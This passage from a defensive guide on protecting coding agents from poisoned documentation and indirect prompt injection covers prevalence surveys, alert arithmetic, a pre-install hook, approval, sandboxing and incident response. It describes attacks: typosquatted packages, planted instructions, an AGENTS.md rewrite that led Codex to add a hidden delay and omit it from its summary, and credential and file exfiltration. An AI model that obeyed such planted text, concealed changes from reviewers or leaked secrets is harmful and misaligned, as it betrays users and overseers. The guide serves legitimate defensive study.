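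The models missed most cases in which the README only linked to the planted instructions, presumably because they saw the link but not the page behind it. A harness should therefore screen every page an agent opens, including pages it reaches through links. The tested models are now old, and Kao and colleagues expect a more detailed prompt to improve detection. But all the poisoned files contained instructions that no legitimate setup guide needs. A wrong package name in an otherwise legitimate guide will be much harder to detect.

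### How rare planted instructions are

A detector's usefulness also depends on how many poisoned pages exist. Common Crawl searched 584,107 llms.txt files by keyword and found mild steering, such as advice to focus on certain pages, in 3,793 of them and promotion, such as requests not to mention competitors, in 102.

Four of the ten most severe matches were genuine, which is about one file in 146,000. All four seemed to come from technically skilled people making a point, and one told the reader to behave like a dog. Three of the six false alarms came from pages explaining how language models or their tools work. The other three came from pages with a harmless phrase that happened to match.

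These files do not represent developer documentation well. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* explains that most of the addresses came from a random sample of sites its crawler could reach. Fewer than 0.5% of the files came from identifiable documentation platforms.

Google searched for prompt injections on ordinary web pages, using monthly Common Crawl archives of two to three billion pages each. It first looked for common phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge the intent of the matches, and finally had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, including research papers and articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to influence search results, requests for AI tools to stay away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Google saw little sophistication in the harmful ones.

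Google also reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no totals, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Forcepoint, April 2026) presents ten websites found by searching for four well-known phrases. Some tried to obtain passwords for online services or payments, and another asked for a poem about corn. Sewani thinks similar wording across sites points to organised tools. But according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

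Unit 42 had described twelve cases in March, plus a scam advertisement that tried to get past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working reviewer of this kind. The most common aim in its data was to make an AI tool produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it searched, so these percentages don't measure how common injections are. One website appears in both Unit 42's list and Forcepoint's, so adding the lists together would count it twice.

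All of these counts are lower bounds on the number of poisoned pages. The searches relied largely on familiar phrases, so they can miss a page that only gives a wrong package name. Common Crawl's archives leave out pages behind logins and most social media. They can also miss an attack that starts and ends between two monthly visits, or a page that shows different text to crawlers. But many of the injections the searches found were jokes or experiments, so a count of injections can overstate the number of serious attacks.

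### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose 1 page in 10,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of poisoned pages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These figures are assumptions, but such a detector would be better than most of those in the previous tables.

If *p* is the share of pages that are poisoned, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

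*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Of a million pages, 100 are poisoned. The detector catches 90 of them but also flags 9,999 clean pages, so only 90 of its 10,089 alerts (0.9%) are correct. At two minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 336 hours to check them all, and would probably stop reading carefully long before the end.

If planted instructions were as rare as in Common Crawl's files, only about one alert in 1,600 would be right.

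The operator can improve this by screening only pages that are more likely to be poisoned. Suppose 2% of the pages changed in the past week, including 80 of the 100 poisoned ones. Suppose 5% of all pages lead an agent to install something, including 90 of the poisoned ones. The last row of the table assumes that pages leading to an install change as often as other pages, and that 80% of the poisoned pages leading to an install changed that week.

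| Pages screened | Number of pages | Poisoned pages among them | Poisoned pages caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Changed in the past week | 20,000 | 80 | 72 | 199 | 27% |
| Lead to an install | 50,000 | 90 | 81 | 499 | 14% |
| Both | 1,000 | 72 | 65 | 9 | 87% |

With both restrictions, the reviewer has 74 alerts to read, which takes about two and a half hours, but the detector catches 65 poisoned pages instead of 90. An operator who can review more alerts might therefore screen all the pages that lead to an install, whether or not they changed recently.

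The false-alarm rate in the last row is probably too low. Pages that lead to an install contain commands and web addresses, which caused errors in many of the scanners that Kao and colleagues tested. If the false-alarm rate on these pages were 10%, only 41% of the alerts would be correct. A reviewer could still handle that, but blocking every flagged page automatically would be a mistake.

Operators should measure the false-alarm rate on the documentation their own agents read, and a few dozen clean pages are too few for this. By the same calculation as for follow rates, a detector has to check about 381 clean pages without a false alarm before the upper limit on its false-alarm rate falls to 1%.

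Screening only recent changes also misses pages like Clerk's, which became dangerous without changing. To catch these, the operator can keep a list of the packages and domains that each page mentions. When a listed package or domain gets its first owner or a new one, the harness should treat every page that mentions it as changed.

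## Limiting what a page can cause, and cleaning up afterwards

Stored copies, pins and screening will all let an occasional poisoned page through, and there may be little time to react once an agent acts on one. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models. According to Bagmar and Saraf, over 119,000 downloads followed in under three hours. Limits on what an agent can do after reading a page therefore have to be in place before it reads the page.

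### Security prompts

The easiest limit to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions. Bagmar and Saraf wrote three security prompts, each more detailed than the last, and tried them on three Codex models with five runs each. In one project, the requirements file silently added an untrusted package source, and in another it pinned a version with a known vulnerability.

| Security prompt | Caught the hidden source | Caught the vulnerable version |
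|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 15 (0%) | 0 of 15 |
| Be careful about security | 5 of 15 (33%) | 0 of 15 |
| Verify package names and sources | 13 of 15 (87%) | 0 of 15 |
| Flag any package source other than PyPI | 14 of 15 (93%) | 0 of 15 |

The 0% starting point may be too low, because the same three models caught the hidden source in 9 of 30 runs in the main tests, also without a security prompt. The improvement is still large, but with only 15 runs, the true detection rate under the most detailed prompt could be anywhere from 70% to 99%.

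None of these prompts mentioned versions. When Bagmar and Saraf told an agent to check every version against known vulnerabilities, it caught the bad one in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. They ran this test on Sonnet 4.6, so it doesn't show that the instruction would work on the Codex models.

An operator who relies on prompts has to anticipate every danger. The poisoned page is also in the agent's context alongside the prompt, and its text may contradict the prompt.

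Asking the agent for a security review after installation can help too. In another test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs, then identified it in all ten when the user casually asked for a security review. The package's code had already run by then, but a harness could request this review automatically after every setup so that cleanup starts within minutes.

### A check before installation

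Bagmar and Saraf's main remedy is a hook for Claude Code, written in about 400 lines of Python. When the agent issues a `pip install` command, the harness passes the command to the hook before running it. The hook makes seven checks:

1. Does the package's name closely resemble that of a popular package?
2. Does the package exist on PyPI?
3. Did it first appear less than 30 days ago?
4. Does the command use an untrusted source?
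5. Do the requirements files contain sources or vulnerable versions that the command doesn't show?
6. Does the command point the installer to a different settings file?
7. Does OSV list a vulnerability in the requested version?

If the hook finds any problem, it blocks the command and returns the reasons to the agent, which can correct the command or ask the developer. To avoid blocking every package that has ever had a flaw, the version check reports a problem only if a fixed release exists, and it gives the lowest fixed version.

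The hook caught 10 of the 11 attacks it targeted. It missed the one in which a program's error message recommended a real but unrelated package, because nothing was wrong with the package itself. Every agent refused to install that package even without the hook. The best pairing of harness and model also caught 10 of the 11 without the hook, and missed only the attack that used vulnerable versions, which the hook caught.

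These results show that the hook works as designed, but not how well it would handle unfamiliar attacks, because Bagmar and Saraf tested it on the scenarios they built it for. They acknowledge that it misses tools that install a project's packages without naming them in the command. It also covers only Python, so it wouldn't have checked the npx command in Clerk's documentation. They suggest that a production version should check the final set of packages the installer selects.

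The name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages (0.5%). One was tomli, which differs from toml by one letter. This rate may not hold for less popular packages, and it excludes the age check, which stops every legitimate package during its first month.

Someone also has to maintain the list of trusted sources. Bagmar and Saraf would let agents install packages from a company's configured private registries without interruption, require confirmation for any unknown source, and block unencrypted ones.

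### Human approval

Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless. To find out, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

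The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative. But independent evidence also suggests that people approve requests with little scrutiny. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but didn't make its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

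Asking users for approval less often doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had requested. People who decided on each action separately let about 40% of the seven through. A second group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, which cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 11. That group let 60% through. They had mostly chosen "ask" over "allow" or "never", so the agent still asked them about many actions, and they usually approved.

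The operator of an agent that reads documentation can set firm rules against actions the agent should never take, and have it ask for approval only in unusual cases. The request should explain what is unusual. "This package is two days old and comes from a source we have never used" is much more useful to a developer than an install command. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so people seem to push back when they have something meaningful to judge.

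### Automated approval

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier makes most approval decisions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the pages the agent has read. Text on a poisoned page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, but the classifier also has no way to determine whether a package name came from the user's usual documentation or from a page someone recently altered.

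By default, the classifier lets an agent install packages that the project already lists. In many of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the bad name, source or version was in such a list. An operator who uses auto mode therefore still needs a package check.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, auto mode missed 17%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic advises against using it to replace careful human review of important infrastructure.

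In the previous example, a page poisoned for two days led to 40 expected compromises. If human approval stopped 13.6% of them, about 35 would remain, while a classifier that stopped 89% would leave about four. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because the commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous and a bad install command usually looks ordinary.

Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newer models in auto mode. The average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks turned off, so the result is probably due mostly to the models themselves.

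### Separating the reader from the actor

An operator can split the work between an agent that reads pages but cannot run commands and another that runs commands but cannot browse. The first agent passes on only what the second needs.

Claude Code does part of this when its fetching tool has a separate model read a page and return an answer. Anthropic describes the tool as "lossy by design", and the answer may omit something because the question didn't ask about it. The separate model can therefore leave out a warning on the page as well as a planted instruction.

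A stricter reader could return only fixed fields, such as a package's name, version and source, for the harness to check. A planted sentence wouldn't fit in these fields, but a wrong package name would, so this design also needs the pre-install check. Fixed fields suit simple lookups better than long guides, whose explanations the second agent may need.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that the second agent may trust the reader's answer more than it would trust the page, because the answer comes from inside the system. In auto mode, the classifier reviews everything the reader did before the reader's results go back. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning but still passes the results on. Anthropic doesn't report how much protection the separation provides.

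### Isolated machines

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, whatever the agent has decided. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default change files only in the project folder and contact only approved domains. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%, so users may review the remaining requests more carefully.

By default, sandboxed commands can still read nearly the whole computer, though the operator can restrict this. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code's default is to show a warning and run commands without it, so a company that depends on the sandbox should change that setting. Some tools, including Docker, don't work inside it. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while Claude Code's own file tools rely on the ordinary permission rules.

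A virtual machine that contains the whole agent leaves fewer gaps. But business customers of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, found that their security software couldn't see inside its virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but this doesn't replace live monitoring. An operator who isolates agents this way should arrange for the logs first, because an investigation will depend on them.

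Neither arrangement protects the project, because the agent has to change files there to do its job. Those files usually include the instruction files and the list of required packages.

### Secrets and outgoing connections

In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The result shows why credentials shouldn't be within an agent's reach, but it doesn't measure how often agents follow instructions in poisoned pages, because the prompt came from the user.

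The online shop's agent can build and test the checkout with a Stripe test key, which can't charge real customers. Someone else then has to handle any work that needs the live key. If an agent needs real access, the operator can give it a temporary credential that works only for that task and is easy to revoke.

If malicious code finds a secret anyway, restricting outgoing connections stops the code from sending it to an unapproved domain. But data can also leave through an approved domain. In one case reported to Anthropic, a malicious file led Claude Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. That service was on the approved list because Cowork couldn't work without it. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the credential issued for that session. Sites such as github.com pose a similar problem because anyone can have an account there.

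These restrictions also interrupt legitimate work. Installing a harmless package may fail until someone approves the domain it downloads from, and people in a hurry may approve too much.

### What a page leaves behind

An agent may copy text from a page to somewhere that later agents will read, as Opus did when it wrote the fake package's name into CLAUDE.md in the Context Hub audit. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious package itself rewrote an instruction file, AGENTS.md, while Codex was working. Codex then followed the new instructions, adding a five-minute delay to a program and leaving it out of the summary for reviewers. OpenAI decided in August 2025 not to change anything, because an attacker who can run code through a package can already do a lot of damage, and NVIDIA considers this a fair assessment.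 Still, the test shows that removing the package isn't enough to clean up after an attack, and that reading an agent's summary is no substitute for checking the changed lines.

Long-term memory and the saved state of scheduled agents can preserve bad text in the same way, since the agent reloads them each time it starts. A memory may also omit its source, as in the OpenClaw study. Dabirsiaghi (2026) found in *Compaction Laundering* that when some coding agents summarise a long session to save space, the summary can omit where a statement came from. Ending affected sessions after an incident is therefore safer than telling the agents to ignore what they read.

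Risky settings can also remain after a poisoned page is gone. LAP warns that malicious code could add an attacker's documentation source to Context Hub's settings, where clearing the cache wouldn't remove it. LAP didn't test this. Saved permissions are also worth checking, because a developer may have forgotten choosing not to be asked again about a domain.

NVIDIA recommends limiting which agents can change instruction files and setting up alerts for unexpected changes. This slows legitimate updates, but such files probably change rarely enough for a person to review each edit.

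### The response procedure

1. Stop the fetches. Block the page in every form agents can read, including plain-text copies and MCP servers, and block any package it recommends. Pause the agents that may have read it. Save a copy of the page, but keep it away from other agents. When Anthropic's staff shared the prompt from their exercise in a chat channel, someone noticed that internal agents read that channel.

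2. Find out which agents read which copy. The publisher can say when the live page was bad, but a stored copy may have been bad at different times.

3. Purge the caches, including any copies in project folders. Save the bad copy and its hash first, then make sure that the replacement is clean.

4. Compare instruction files, memories, settings and lists of required packages with versions from before the incident. If malicious code ran on a computer, rebuild the computer. LAP notes that such code can install a background program that remains after someone removes the package.

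5. Replace every secret that the code could have read, and cancel the old ones. Do this from a clean computer, and don't wait for the earlier steps if there is evidence that the code ran. Credentials for publishing software are especially urgent because a thief can use them to poison every package the victim maintains.

6. Notify the publisher and the package registry. Send the publisher the saved text and the times. The registry needs the exact package name and version. Anyone who copied the affected project also needs a warning.

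7. Retest. Give the saved page to an agent on a disposable machine, and check that the new limits stop the attack and that a clean version of the page still works. Then bring the paused agents back.

### An incident at the online shop

Suppose the shop uses a small software library to print shipping labels, and an intruder changes the package name in the library's setup guide. The shop's agents read a stored copy of the guide that refreshes once a week. Agents A, B and C run on separate computers, and only B's computer has the pre-install check.

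| Time | What happens | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 November, 14:00 | The intruder changes the guide | The publisher's records |
| Tuesday 3 November, 03:10 | The shop's cache stores the altered guide | The cache's refresh log |
| Tuesday, 10:42 | Agent A reads the guide and installs the package | The cache's access log and the harness's command log |
| Tuesday, 10:45 | The package contacts an unfamiliar domain | The DNS log |
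| Wednesday 4 November, 09:00 | The publisher repairs the guide | The publisher's records |
| Wednesday, 11:20 | Agent B reads the stored copy and writes the package name into CLAUDE.md, but the check blocks the installation | The cache's access log, the hook's log and the project's Git history |
| Thursday 5 November, 09:15 | Agent C reads the changed CLAUDE.md and installs the package | The Git history and the harness's command log |
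| Thursday, 16:00 | The publisher warns its users | The publisher's message |

A search limited to reads between Monday afternoon and Wednesday morning, when the live guide was bad, would find agent A but miss agent B. A search for every read of the stored copy would find both but miss agent C, which never opened the guide. The operator could find agent C by following the change to CLAUDE.md or by searching all the command logs for the package name.

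On Thursday afternoon, the operator blocks the guide and the package, pauses all three agents and saves the bad copy. They then purge the cache and restore the CLAUDE.md file from Monday morning. A's and C's computers need rebuilding, and every secret on them needs replacing. B's computer probably doesn't need rebuilding, because the package never ran there, but the operator still reviews everything agent B changed after reading the guide. The operator then reports the package, adds the pre-install check to A's and C's computers, and retests on Friday.

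The harness's ordinary logs may not be enough for this investigation. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains that Claude Code's exported logs record each tool's name, the time and the size of the result, but by default leave out the tool's inputs and the text it returned. The log would show that agent A fetched something at 10:42, but not which page. One setting adds addresses and commands, but shortens long ones. Recording the returned text requires another setting and a tracing feature, and the log cuts off long text, at 60 KB by default. For most web fetches, this text is probably the reading model's answer rather than the original page. The company should manage these settings centrally, because a project's own settings can otherwise turn the logs off.

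If nobody kept the text the agents read, the operator may not be able to find out exactly what it said. The repaired page no longer shows it, and a saved hash can prove that the stored copy differed from the clean guide, but not how. The publisher may still have the altered version, unless the intruder changed the text only on the server or showed agents a different page. Without the text, the operator can't tell whether the package name was the only change, and would have to review all the work that agents A and B did after reading the guide, including code unrelated to the package.

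Even a complete copy of the page wouldn't show what the package stole. The DNS log records the domain the package contacted, but not the contents of the connection. Anthropic warns that if the agent itself sent data through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The operator therefore has to assume the attacker has every secret the package or the agent could reach.

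At 200 reads a day and 60 KB per read, a year of saved text takes up only about 4.4 GB, and much less if the operator stores each distinct version once and logs its hash with every read. The archive may contain private information, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date. The Polish regulator's website was compromised for nearly four months before anyone raised the alarm, so deleting the text after 30 days could be too soon.
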